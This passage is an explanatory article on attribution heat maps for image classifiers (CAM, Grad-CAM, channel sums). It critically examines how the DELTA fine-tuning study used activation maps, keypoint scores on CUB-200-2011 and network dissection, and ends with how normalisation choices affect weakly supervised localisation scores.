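# Attribution maps as evidence of what a vision network attends to: normalisation, weak points and checks against annotated parts

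## Activation maps, attribution maps and the claims they support

An attribution map is a heat map laid over an image to show how much each region contributed to a neural network's output. Many papers call it a saliency map. Most of these networks are image classifiers, which take a photograph and score each class on a fixed list, such as a list of bird species. The map is meant to show what a developer cannot tell from the scores alone, such as whether the network picked out a gull by its beak or by the water behind it.

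Researchers also use these maps to compare training recipes. They train one network with a standard recipe and another with a new one, compare their heat maps, and argue that the new recipe makes the network use better features, such as the bird instead of the branch. The argument holds only if the maps reflect what each network does with the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the methods, conclude that every method relies on assumptions and that a map is meaningful only relative to them. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order.

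### From pixels to a class score

The simplest maps come from convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, which are grids of learned numbers, across its input. At each position, it multiplies each filter's numbers by the input values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter produces a grid called a feature map, with high values where the local pattern matches the filter. Each feature map occupies one channel of the layer's output. A step called ReLU then usually replaces negative values with zero.

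Later layers work on the output of earlier ones, and pooling layers shrink the grids along the way, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small block, so the last grids are coarse. In VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, an image of 224 by 224 pixels ends up as 512 channels of 7 by 7 cells (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2016, *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval*). Each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, but pixels well outside the block can also affect its value.

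A single channel can respond to several different parts, not just one such as a beak. Wei and colleagues found that channel 464 of their network responded to the tail of a pine warbler in one photograph and to the head of a black-capped vireo in another. Guo and Farrell (2018), in *Aligned to the Object, not to the Image*, show a channel in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, another standard network, that responds to red beaks, crowns, throats and eyes.

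To get from grids to a decision, many networks apply global average pooling, which replaces each channel with the mean of its cells. A linear classifier then multiplies each mean by a weight for the class in question and adds up the results to get the logit, the raw score of that class. Finally, the softmax function converts the logits of all classes into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods mostly explain the logit rather than the probability, since the probability of "gull" can rise merely because the logit of "tern" has fallen.

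Few researchers train such a network from scratch for a small task. They usually fine-tune one that has already learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, by continuing its training on their own images. The network's earlier training affects how one should read its maps.

### Three maps from one layer

Write Aₖ(i,j) for the value of channel k at row i and column j of the last convolutional layer, and Z for the number of cells in its grid. The simplest map adds up the channels:

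S(i,j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i,j)

An activation map adds up a layer's channels at each position. It doesn't depend on any class or on anything the network does after that layer. Wei and colleagues used it to find the main object in a photograph, reasoning that a place where many channels respond at once is more likely to be object than background. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, add up absolute values instead, which gives the same result after a ReLU. They call the result an attention map and train small networks to imitate the attention maps of large ones. They acknowledge that the name assumes the size of an activation indicates how important that neuron is for the given image.

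One of Wei and colleagues' own results shows why that assumption needs care. They computed the channel sum for photographs from a bird dataset, using a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and not fine-tuned on birds. They then drew a box around the largest connected patch of cells above the map's mean. In 76.79% of the images, this box matched the annotated one, meaning that the overlap of the two boxes was more than half of the area they covered together. When they kept all the cells above the mean instead of only the largest patch, the figure was 45.18%. The network had never been trained to tell the dataset's 200 species apart, so when a fine-tuned network's channel sum lands on the bird, fine-tuning may not be the reason.

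The class activation map, or CAM, brings in the classifier. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, multiply each channel by wₖ, the weight that the linear classifier gives it for the chosen class:

M(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j)

With global average pooling and no constant term, the logit is y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i,j). Swapping the order of the two sums gives y = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i,j), so the logit is exactly the mean of the map. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooled value as a sum instead of the usual mean, which changes only the scale.) This requires a network with only the pooling and one linear layer between the last convolutional layer and the output. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to remove layers from existing networks and retrain them, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

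Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removes the restriction. Its weights come from gradients. The gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j) measures how fast the logit changes when that one value changes slightly, and Grad-CAM averages it over the grid to get a single weight per channel:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

G(i,j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i,j) )

On a network of the kind CAM requires, the gradient equals wₖ/Z in every cell, so αₖ also equals wₖ/Z. Grad-CAM is then CAM divided by Z, with negative values set to zero. On other networks the gradient varies from cell to cell, and *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows that averaging it can highlight regions that the later layers don't use.

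A grid of four cells is enough to see the three maps disagree. Suppose the layer has two channels, the classifier gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −0.5, and the values are these:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 (weight 1) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Channel 2 (weight −0.5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Channel sum | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| CAM | 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
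| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The channel means are 1.25 and 1, so the logit is 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. The four CAM values add up to 3, so their mean is also 0.75. The top right cell is twice as strong as the bottom left in the channel sum, but in the CAM it counts against the class, while the bottom left counts in favour. If the class were a seabird and the right-hand column held leaves, a reader of the channel sum would report that the network attends to the leaves and might conclude that they raise the seabird score, when in fact they lower it.

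Grad-CAM's final ReLU gives the right-hand column a zero, the same value that a patch of blank sky would get, so the map hides evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted only the regions that support the class. When they removed the ReLU, the share of ImageNet images in which their method failed to name and box the object correctly rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. That is a good reason to keep the ReLU when the aim is to find objects, but the test doesn't show whether the network used the negative evidence. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, criticises work on CAM variants for often confusing the ability to locate an object with the ability to explain a decision.

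Software processes all three maps in the same way before displaying them. It upsamples the grid, stretching it to the size of the photograph by filling in values between the cells. This interpolation produces the soft contours of a printed heat map, because a 7 by 7 grid is too coarse to trace the outline of a beak. The software also rescales the values, usually for each image separately, and the choice of rescaling formula can change which network appears to do better.

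### What "attends to" can mean

The claim that a network attends to the beak may mean that the cells over the beak are strongly active (activation), that those cells push the class score up or down (contribution), or that changing the bird's beak would change the score (reliance). The channel sum is evidence of activation only. CAM gives the exact contribution of each cell in the last layer. Neither measures reliance, which requires an experiment, such as painting over the beak and running the network again.

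Zagoruyko and Komodakis define attention in two ways, first by the size of activations and then by the gradient at the input pixels. They reason that if a small change at a pixel can have a large effect on the output, it is logical to say that the network is "paying attention" to that pixel. This second definition comes close to reliance, but it covers only very small changes, not large ones such as removing a beak.

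Even in the toy network above, a cell can contribute nothing to the logit overall while the network still relies on a feature there. If one cell has the value 2 in the first channel and 4 in the second, its channel sum is 6, the highest on the grid. Its CAM value is 2 − 2 = 0, so the cell looks irrelevant on that map. But editing the photograph so that only the second channel drops to zero there raises the logit by 0.5. The network relies on whatever feature drives the second channel, but the CAM doesn't show this because the two channels' contributions cancel.

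The opposite failure, a hot cell over a part that hardly matters, can arise because a cell may describe more than its own patch of the image, or something else entirely. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and let every patch draw information from every other. They have their own maps, such as attention rollout, which multiplies the patch-to-patch weights through the layers. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested what the features at each part of a bird describe in these networks. They trained linear classifiers to predict attributes of the bird's parts, such as the colour of its bill, from the features at one part only. With DINOv3, a recent transformer, wing features predicted head attributes almost as well as head features did, and the reverse was also true.

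Some of that could arise because bill colour and wing colour go together in many species. To separate the two explanations, Aniraj and colleagues also masked out all but one part of the bird before computing features. The gap between right part and wrong part was then much larger, so most of the effect came from the network mixing information across the bird. If such a network's heat map highlights the beak, it may therefore mark a place where the network has stored information about the whole bird. The experiment covers transformers. Convolutional networks may mix information less, though their deep cells also draw on wide areas of the image.

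Sarpong and Commey put the general point in causal terms. A feature's causal effect is the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on that feature. Most attribution methods, including every method that uses gradients, compute an association relative to some reference, which equals a causal effect only under assumptions that papers rarely state. Intervening also requires choosing how to change the feature. For example, covering the beak with a grey square removes the beak but also adds a shape that the network may react to.

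Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion, a procedure that masks one patch of the image after another and records how the class score changes. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. This ordering supports their conclusion that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the other methods. However, a correlation of 0.254 means that Grad-CAM's ranking of regions is a poor guide to how masking them would change the score. Occlusion is an imperfect standard, since its results depend on the size of the mask, so the low correlation does not prove that Grad-CAM is wrong. It does mean that a Grad-CAM map cannot substitute for the masking experiment.

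A map can still point to something worth testing. In the same paper, Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The heat maps highlighted faces and hair. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network was misclassifying female doctors and male nurses. After the researchers balanced the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The maps led the researchers to suspect that the network relied on gender, but most of the evidence for this came from the pattern of mistakes and the retraining.

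### Faithfulness and plausibility

People judge a heat map by whether it makes sense to them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies here without change. If a network recognises gulls by the sea behind them, a faithful map will highlight the sea and look wrong to people. A map that highlights the beak would look right, even to an ornithologist, but would be misleading about how the network recognises gulls.

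In their clearest example, which is hypothetical, an explanation system highlights words in a text. When the model's answer is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon get better at telling good answers from bad because the correct ones come with more plausible explanations, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Success with users therefore shows only that the plausibility of the explanations correlates with the accuracy of the answers.

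In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. They favoured VGG-16 by an average of 1.27 when the maps combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. It is useful that the workers could pick the better network from its maps, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument this is no evidence that the maps were faithful.

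Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules from this. Tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of quality, because people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would not need the explanation. Nor should they use human-supplied labels as the right answer, since those record what the model ought to do. One can instead test the map on the model by erasing the regions that the map ranks highest and checking that the decision changes, or erasing the lowest and checking that it does not. The deletion test is a version of this for images. It masks regions in the order of the map's ranking and records how the class probability falls. Even these tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing.

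They also describe an assumption made in much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method that gives different maps for two networks with identical decisions is unfaithful. A paper that compares training methods instead treats the difference as a finding about the networks. The assumption seldom applies strictly, because two real networks with similar accuracy will not agree on every image, but the conflict remains. When two maps differ, the networks may differ in what they use, or the method may be responding to something that has no bearing on the decision, and the maps alone cannot show which.

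Heat maps still have some value despite these problems. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation is an approximation and someone will always find an input on which it fails. They would rather assess how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input.

### Birds with marked parts

To score maps numerically, researchers need images annotated with the locations of objects or their parts. Many use CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. The usual split has 5,994 images for training and 5,794 for testing. Each photograph comes with its species, a box around the bird, 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colour, and the positions of 15 parts: back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead,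 nape, tail, throat, and the left and right eye, leg and wing.

Paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, marked the part positions, or keypoints. Five workers per image clicked on each part or recorded that it was not visible, and Wah and colleagues used the median of the clicks as the true position. Each keypoint therefore has a visibility flag, so a scoring program can skip hidden parts, such as the right eye of a bird in left profile.

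The workers did not always agree, so Wah and colleagues accounted for this when measuring error. They divided the distance between a predicted part and its keypoint by the standard deviation of the workers' clicks for that part, so that an average worker would score about 1. Their baseline part detector scored 2.47. Wings are especially difficult because, as Guo and Farrell point out, they are broad surfaces and it is hard to say which pixel represents a wing. Guo and Farrell's detector, which was trained on the keypoints, placed the beak correctly in 96.8% of cases and the left leg in 80.2%.

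Scores for heat maps are usually cruder. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) describes the keypoints as a common way to evaluate part-level localisation. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) uses a version of the pointing game that counts a hit if the map's highest-scoring patch lies within one patch of the keypoint. The tolerance is the same for an eye and a wing, although the workers' clicks spread much further on some parts than on others. It is also generous on a 7 by 7 grid, where one cell can contain a small bird's eye, beak and forehead.

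A keypoint score measures plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. It compares a map with the locations of bird parts, marked by people who knew nothing about the network. A high score for the beak shows that the map peaks near beaks, but showing that the network needs the beak requires changing the beak in the image.

The dataset's photographs came from Flickr, and according to its page at Caltech, some of the test images may also be in ImageNet. A network pretrained on ImageNet may therefore have been trained on some of the test images before fine-tuning.

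## The DELTA study: four fine-tuning methods compared by their activation maps

Fine-tuning a large network on a few thousand photographs risks over-fitting, in which the network learns patterns in the training images that don't hold for new ones. Developers reduce this risk with a regulariser, often a penalty added to the loss, the number that training reduces. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *DELTA*, proposed a new penalty and used activation maps to argue that it makes a network focus on more useful parts of the image. In 2021 they published a longer journal version, *Knowledge Distillation with Attention for Deep Transfer Learning of Convolutional Networks*, which adds a count of the concepts that individual channels respond to. They tested every method on the birds of CUB-200-2011, so readers can compare the maps with the networks' accuracy.

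### What each method penalises

The usual penalty is weight decay, also known as L2. Write w for the list of all the network's parameters, the learned numbers in its filters and classifier. The penalty is

Ω = (α/2) ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and α sets the strength. L2 pulls every parameter towards zero. That is reasonable for a network that starts from random numbers, but in fine-tuning it also pulls the network away from what it learned on ImageNet.

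Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed pulling the parameters towards their starting values instead. Their penalty is L2-SP, where SP stands for starting point:

Ω = (α/2) ‖u − u⁰‖² + (β/2) ‖v‖²

Here u stands for the parameters inherited from the source network, which was trained on ImageNet, and u⁰ for their values before fine-tuning. The parameters v belong to the new last layer, which scores dog breeds or bird species instead of ImageNet's classes. They have no starting values worth keeping, so they get ordinary weight decay.

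L2-SP preserves more of the source network's abilities than L2. After fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs, which contains photographs of 120 breeds, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine put the original ImageNet classifier back on top of the network and tested it on ImageNet again. Accuracy had fallen by 14.1 percentage points with L2 and by 4.7 with L2-SP. Accuracy on Stanford Dogs was also higher with L2-SP, at 85.1% compared with 81.4% for L2.

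DELTA penalises changes in what the network computes, not changes in its parameters. Write Fⱼ(w, x) for the feature map of channel j, after the ReLU, when the network with parameters w receives image x. With w⁰ for the source network's parameters, the penalty for one image is

Ω(x) = Σⱼ Wⱼ ‖Fⱼ(w, x) − Fⱼ(w⁰, x)‖²

plus weight decay on the new last layer. During training, every image goes through both the source network and the network in training, and the penalty grows with the squared difference between their feature maps, cell by cell. The parameters may move a long way as long as the feature maps stay similar.

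Wⱼ is the weight of channel j. In the version without channel weights, every channel counts equally. To set the weights in the full version, Li, Xiong and colleagues switch channels off. They freeze the source network, train a new last layer on the target images and record the loss. Then they set one filter to zero and record the loss again:

Wⱼ = (loss with channel j off) − (loss with all channels on)

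They add up these differences over the training images and put the totals through a softmax, which makes the weights positive and their sum one. If switching off three channels raised the loss by 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. DELTA would then hold the first channel close to its old behaviour and leave the third fairly free to learn something else. (The pseudocode in the journal version subtracts in the opposite order, which would protect the least useful channels. The formula and the explanation beside it agree with each other, so this is probably a misprint.)

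Switching off a channel in the frozen source network and recording the loss shows whether the network needs that channel for the new task. It doesn't show which features of the photograph the channel depends on. The DELTA study did not run a similar test on the fine-tuned networks and used activation maps for them instead.

### Maps of hand-picked channels

Li, Xiong and colleagues first compared each filter's parameters before and after fine-tuning. In ResNet-101, about 90% of the filters moved further from their starting values with DELTA than with L2-SP. They suggest that DELTA finds new uses for channels that were hardly active in the source network, and call this "unactivated channel re-usage".

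To illustrate it, they selected channels with low activation in the source network and drew each channel's activation map for five networks: the source network and the four fine-tuned ones. They min-max normalised each map, replacing every value a with

(a − minimum of the map) / (maximum of the map − minimum of the map)

The journal version prints three rows of five maps for dogs and three for birds. According to the paper, DELTA without channel weights produces roughly the same maps as the older methods, while full DELTA shows "obviously improved concentration", with many strongly active pixels around the animals' heads.

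These channels are not a neutral sample. Switching off a channel that is barely active on the target images will often make little difference to the loss, so DELTA gives that channel a low weight and lets it change. L2-SP keeps the channel's parameters close to their original values, and DELTA without channel weights keeps its feature map close to the original. The authors therefore compared the methods on the channels where full DELTA should differ most from its competitors. On the channels that DELTA protects, its maps should have looked much like the source network's. The choice also puts the source network at a disadvantage, because the authors picked channels that were weak there, and almost any retraining could make them look more active.

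The DELTA study doesn't report the number of channels selected, the cut-off for "low" or the layer used. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-101 has 2,048 channels, so a few rows could show a real change in those channels without showing what the rest of the layer does. Min-max normalisation also hides how strong each map was, so a channel that is still nearly inactive can look vivid.

Comparing the maps in a row also requires that a channel have the same role in all five networks. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine had pointed out that matching individual activations before and after fine-tuning makes sense only if few channels switch roles. They checked this on Stanford Dogs with R², which measures how well a channel's old activations predict its new ones, with 1 being a perfect prediction. With L2-SP, R² was close to 1 in the first layers and around 0.6 in the deepest, while with L2 it fell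 to quite low values in the deepest layers.

A row from a deep layer may therefore compare different detectors, especially in the L2 column. According to the paper, this applies to DELTA as well, since these channels were selected to show that DELTA had repurposed them. If channel 50 responds to dogs' heads after DELTA but not after L2-SP, the L2-SP network may still have an equally good head detector in channel 900, and a picture of channel 50 alone would not show it.

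The authors sampled dog photographs at random from the test set for their analysis, but they don't say how they chose the few they printed. A reader can't tell whether the concentration on heads is typical or whether these photographs showed it best.

The journal version also opens with a figure in which the source network, two networks fine-tuned with L2 and L2-SP, and one trained with the unweighted feature-map penalty all respond strongly to flowers and grass around a dog. Li, Xiong and colleagues infer that the pre-trained features "pay attentions" to inappropriate visual concepts and so are not discriminative for the new task. Their accuracy figures fit this inference poorly. With ResNet-101, the frozen source features and a new last layer classified 84.7% of the Stanford Dogs images correctly, compared with 83.3% for the network fine-tuned with L2. This is probably because the Stanford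 Dogs photographs come from ImageNet, so the source network had already learned about these breeds. Li, Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether the grass affected the breed scores.

### Activation at the bird parts

Li, Xiong and colleagues also computed a score over all the CUB test images, so that it would not depend on which photographs were chosen. For each method, they averaged the "normalized activations" at the visible keypoints of the 15 annotated parts. The table lists these scores with the CUB accuracy of ResNet-101, which they report as an average of five runs. The accuracy in the first row comes from the frozen source features with a new last layer.

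| Method | Average activation at keypoints | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Source network | 5.298 | 61.5% |
| L2 | 5.392 | 78.4% |
| L2-SP | 6.258 | 79.5% |
| DELTA without channel weights | 6.241 | 78.9% |
| DELTA | 6.367 | 80.5% |

The authors conclude that "DELTA focused on more discriminate features for bird recognition". The table supports this reading, since its two columns put the five methods in the same order and both show the small dip from L2-SP to DELTA without channel weights.

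Accuracy and keypoint activation do not rise in proportion. Fine-tuning with L2 instead of freezing the features adds 16.9 percentage points of accuracy, by far the largest gain in the table, and cuts the share of misclassified birds from more than a third to about a fifth. Yet it raises keypoint activation by only 1.8%. Moving from L2 to L2-SP adds 1.1 points of accuracy and raises keypoint activation by 16%. If keypoint activation measured how much a network uses the features that distinguish bird species, one would expect the change from frozen features to L2 to raise it most.

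Fine-tuning with L2 could plausibly improve recognition in ways that the score does not measure, for example by making channels respond to finer differences in a beak that they already covered. If so, a network can become much better at using the beak without a higher score, and a higher score is weak evidence that a network uses the beak better.

It is also unclear what the numbers measure. The pictures use values scaled from 0 to 1, which can't average 5 or 6. Neither version of the paper states the scale of the keypoint score, and the short README that Li, Xiong and colleagues published with their code doesn't either. The paper also doesn't specify the layer, or whether the score covers all its channels or only selected ones.

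Perhaps the authors added up the scaled values at the 15 parts before averaging over images. Dividing by 15 would then give 0.35 for the source network and 0.42 for DELTA, as fractions of each map's range. If so, a network could raise its score with maps that are high nearly everywhere. For example, a map with 0 in one cell and 1 in all the others would score close to the maximum on almost any photograph, though it would not show where the bird is.

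The numbers may instead be raw activations, which depend on the overall strength of the layer. If a network's last feature maps feed a linear classifier, doubling every value in those maps and halving the classifier's weights leaves every class score the same but doubles the raw keypoint score. A difference in overall strength could also explain the 16% jump from L2 to L2-SP if the scores are raw. L2 pulls all parameters towards zero, which may weaken activations across the whole image, and L2-SP largely removes that pull. This is a guess, but the published numbers can't rule it out.

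The score also depends on the mix of keypoints. Seven of the 15 parts are on the head or neck: the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and two eyes. Several of them often share a cell, so a channel that fires on the head can score well while missing the wings, legs and tail. DELTA's maps concentrated around heads in the pictures, so its small lead in the score may reflect the same tendency. That would be of some use for checking whether DELTA's channels find heads, but species also differ in their wings and tails, and the average doesn't show how well the channels find each part.

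The keypoint score would be more informative alongside a measure of activation away from the parts, which the paper doesn't report. If that activation rose as much as activation at the keypoints, the network would be no more focused on the bird than before. The paper also gives no spread for the keypoint scores, although each experiment was run five times and the paper reports spreads of about 0.1 points for accuracy on CUB. DELTA leads L2-SP by 1.7% in keypoint activation, but without the scores of separate runs, we can't tell whether repeating the training with different random seeds would reverse the order.

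In the journal version, Li, Xiong and colleagues apply their channel weights to L2-SP, penalising changes in some filters' parameters more than in others. Accuracy on CUB fell to 77.8%, below ordinary L2-SP and even below L2. A keypoint score for this network could have tested the link between the score and accuracy by showing whether activation at the parts fell too, but they report scores only for the original five networks.

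Neither version of the paper includes an experiment that alters the parts, so the score can't establish that a network relies on them. If the jump in keypoint activation means that the L2-SP network relies more on the parts than the L2 network does, covering the beak should reduce the L2-SP network's accuracy more, and changing the background should reduce it less.

DELTA had the highest average accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered six datasets or training-set sizes and two network architectures. On CUB, though, its advantage depends on image preparation. Keeping each photograph's proportions and averaging predictions over ten crops raised L2 to 81.7%, L2-SP to 82.3% and DELTA to 82.6%, each with a spread of about 0.2 points. This reduced DELTA's lead over L2-SP from 1 point to 0.3, and plain L2 with the better preparation beat DELTA without it. Networks with such similar accuracy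 are unlikely to differ much in what they attend to, unless different features happen to work about equally well.

### Counting concepts in channels

The count added in 2021 uses network dissection, a method that labels channels by the kind of thing they respond to. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Network Dissection* (2017). The method runs a network on Broden, a collection of photographs in which people or software have marked objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel, it sets a threshold exceeded by only 0.5% of the channel's values across the collection. It then upsamples each activation map and keeps the region above the threshold.

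The next step compares this region with the region marked for each concept, such as "dog" or "leg". The measure is intersection over union:

IoU = (total overlap of the two regions) / (total area covered by either)

Both totals run over all images with labels of the relevant kind. A channel counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04, and it takes the label of the concept it matches best. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts detected by at least one channel. The threshold is the same for every image, unlike the scaling in min-max normalisation, so a channel whose activations stay below it throughout a photograph contributes nothing there.

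The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this choice and notes that even the best examples in the original paper reach an IoU of only 30%. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which answers part of the objection. They also asked online workers whether the labels described what the channels picked out. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the workers accepted 71% of the method's labels, against 91% of labels written by people. The labels are therefore often sensible, even if the channels match them loosely.

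Li, Xiong and colleagues dissected the last convolutional layer of ResNet-101 after fine-tuning on each of four datasets. DELTA had more unique detectors than L2-SP on all four: 196 against 179 for indoor scenes, 203 against 184 for dogs, 178 against 165 for general objects and 163 against 144 for birds.

| Fine-tuned on CUB | Objects | Scenes | Parts | Textures | Colours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
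| L2-SP | 46 | 40 | 15 | 42 | 1 | 144 |
| DELTA | 49 | 51 | 18 | 44 | 1 | 163 |

A consistent lead on four datasets is better evidence than a few pictures that the methods differ, but the difference is not the one the pictures suggested. Of the 19 additional detectors in the bird network, 11 are for scenes and only 3 for parts. If DELTA made the network concentrate on the bird, most of the gain would probably not come from scenes. The results on dogs fit that explanation better, with 6 more detectors for parts, 6 for scenes and 7 for objects.

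Dissection also uses Broden's photographs rather than the bird photographs, so a channel that detects bedrooms there may respond to something quite different in a picture of a gull, or to nothing. The result depends on the list of concepts too. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a later version of the dissection paper, points out that a channel gets no credit for matching a concept that Broden lacks. A channel tuned to a wing pattern that separates two species of tern would probably get no credit, even though bird recognition needs features like that.

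The scene detectors may be left over from training on ImageNet. DELTA's penalty keeps the feature maps of useful channels close to those of the source network, which could preserve general-purpose detectors that L2-SP alters. A count for the source network would test this explanation, but the paper gives counts only for DELTA and L2-SP. Counts for DELTA without channel weights would show whether the weights contributed to the result.

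A more serious problem is that the count of unique detectors depends on whether features line up with single channels, as Bau and colleagues show. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a weighted mixture of the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, although the information in the layer was unchanged. A network that reverses the rotation at its next step gives exactly the same output for every image. Two networks can therefore have very different counts even though their outputs depend on the input image in the same way.

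Training can have a similar effect. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activations during training, accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell considerably. They suggest that the rescaling lets the network mix its channels more easily. DELTA compares feature maps channel by channel, so it may keep features in their original channels better than L2-SP does. That alone could produce extra detectors, even if the network still used the same features to identify a bird.

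Random variation is a smaller worry here than for the keypoint score. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from different random starting points and got similar counts. Li, Xiong and colleagues give only one count per method and dataset, so the exact gap of 19 might change if the training were repeated, but DELTA was ahead on all four datasets.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* adds that dissection doesn't reveal whether a channel plays the role its label suggests. Testing this requires removing the channel and seeing how the network's behaviour changes. For the bird networks, one could switch off the 11 additional scene detectors and check whether the species scores change. If the scores stayed the same, the detectors would be irrelevant to bird recognition, even if they matched their labels well.

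Later work on fine-tuning has used both activation and removal as evidence. *Pay Attention to Features, Transfer Learn Faster CNNs* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that builds on DELTA, and shares three authors with the journal paper. To motivate the method, Wang and colleagues took the 20 channels that responded most to dog photographs in each of three layers of ResNet-101, and compared the channels' average maximum activation on dogs and on ImageNet. They infer that in deeper layers more channels are either specialised for dogs or irrelevant to them. The selection again favours the result, since channels chosen for their response to dogs will tend to respond more to dogs than to other things.

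But Wang and colleagues then remove channels. Small added networks predict which channels matter for each image, and the main network skips the rest. With a tenth of the usual computation, their network was 11.07% more accurate on Stanford Dogs than the best competing method. A network can therefore recognise dogs well without computing most of its channels for a given photograph. But this network learned to work without those channels during training, so an ordinary fine-tuned network may still use them.

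## Object localisation: how the choice of normalisation changes the ranking

In the DELTA pictures, min-max scaling hid how strong each map was, but there is no way to tell how much this swayed readers. Research on object localisation can measure the effect of rescaling, because it derives a box from the rescaled map and scores that box.

Weakly supervised object localisation means drawing a box around an object using a network trained only on class labels, which cost far less than boxes. The standard approach takes a classifier's CAM for the correct class and rescales its values to between about 0 and 1. It then keeps the cells at or above a threshold τ, such as 0.2, and draws the tightest box around the largest connected patch of them. The box usually counts as correct if its IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5.

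*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) introduced the scores that most later work uses. MaxBoxAcc is the share of images with a correct box at the τ that works best for the whole dataset. A later version, MaxBoxAccV2, averages the results for IoU limits of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and considers every connected patch instead of only the largest. For datasets with object outlines, PxAP measures how well the map separates the object's pixels from the rest, averaged over thresholds.

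### Four ways to rescale a map

Write F for the map of one image and F′ for the rescaled map. Pctₚ(F) is the p-th percentile, the value that p% of the map's cells fall below. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, compare four formulas:

Min-max: F′ = (F − min F) / (max F − min F)

Max: F′ = F / max F

PaS: F′ = (F − min F) / Pctₚ(F − min F)

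IVR: F′ = (F − Pctₚ(F)) / (max F − Pctₚ(F))

PaS stands for "percentile as a standard for thresholding". Bae, Noh and Kim proposed it in 2020 to stop a few very high values from making the rest of the map look weak, and set the percentile p to 90. Kim and colleagues themselves proposed IVR, or inferior value removal, to guard against very low values.

Min-max scaling gives the same result for a map a and for ca + b, where c is any positive number and b is any constant, because b cancels in both differences and c cancels in the division. PaS and IVR have the same property. Max normalisation removes c but not b, so its result still depends on how far the map's values are from zero.

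Suppose one network's CAM has the values 4, 2, 1 and 0, and another's has 5.04, 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00, which is the first map multiplied by 0.01, plus 5. Min-max normalisation turns both into 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the nearly flat second map gets full contrast. But the first cell contributes 57% of the logit in the first network and 25% in the second, which is about an even share. Max normalisation would keep the second map nearly flat, with values from 0.99 to 1.

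Min-max scaling is also sensitive to a single low cell. The table shows what happens to the map 4, 2, 1, 0 when its last value drops to −4.

| Normalisation | Map 4, 2, 1, 0 | Map 4, 2, 1, −4 |
|---|---|---|
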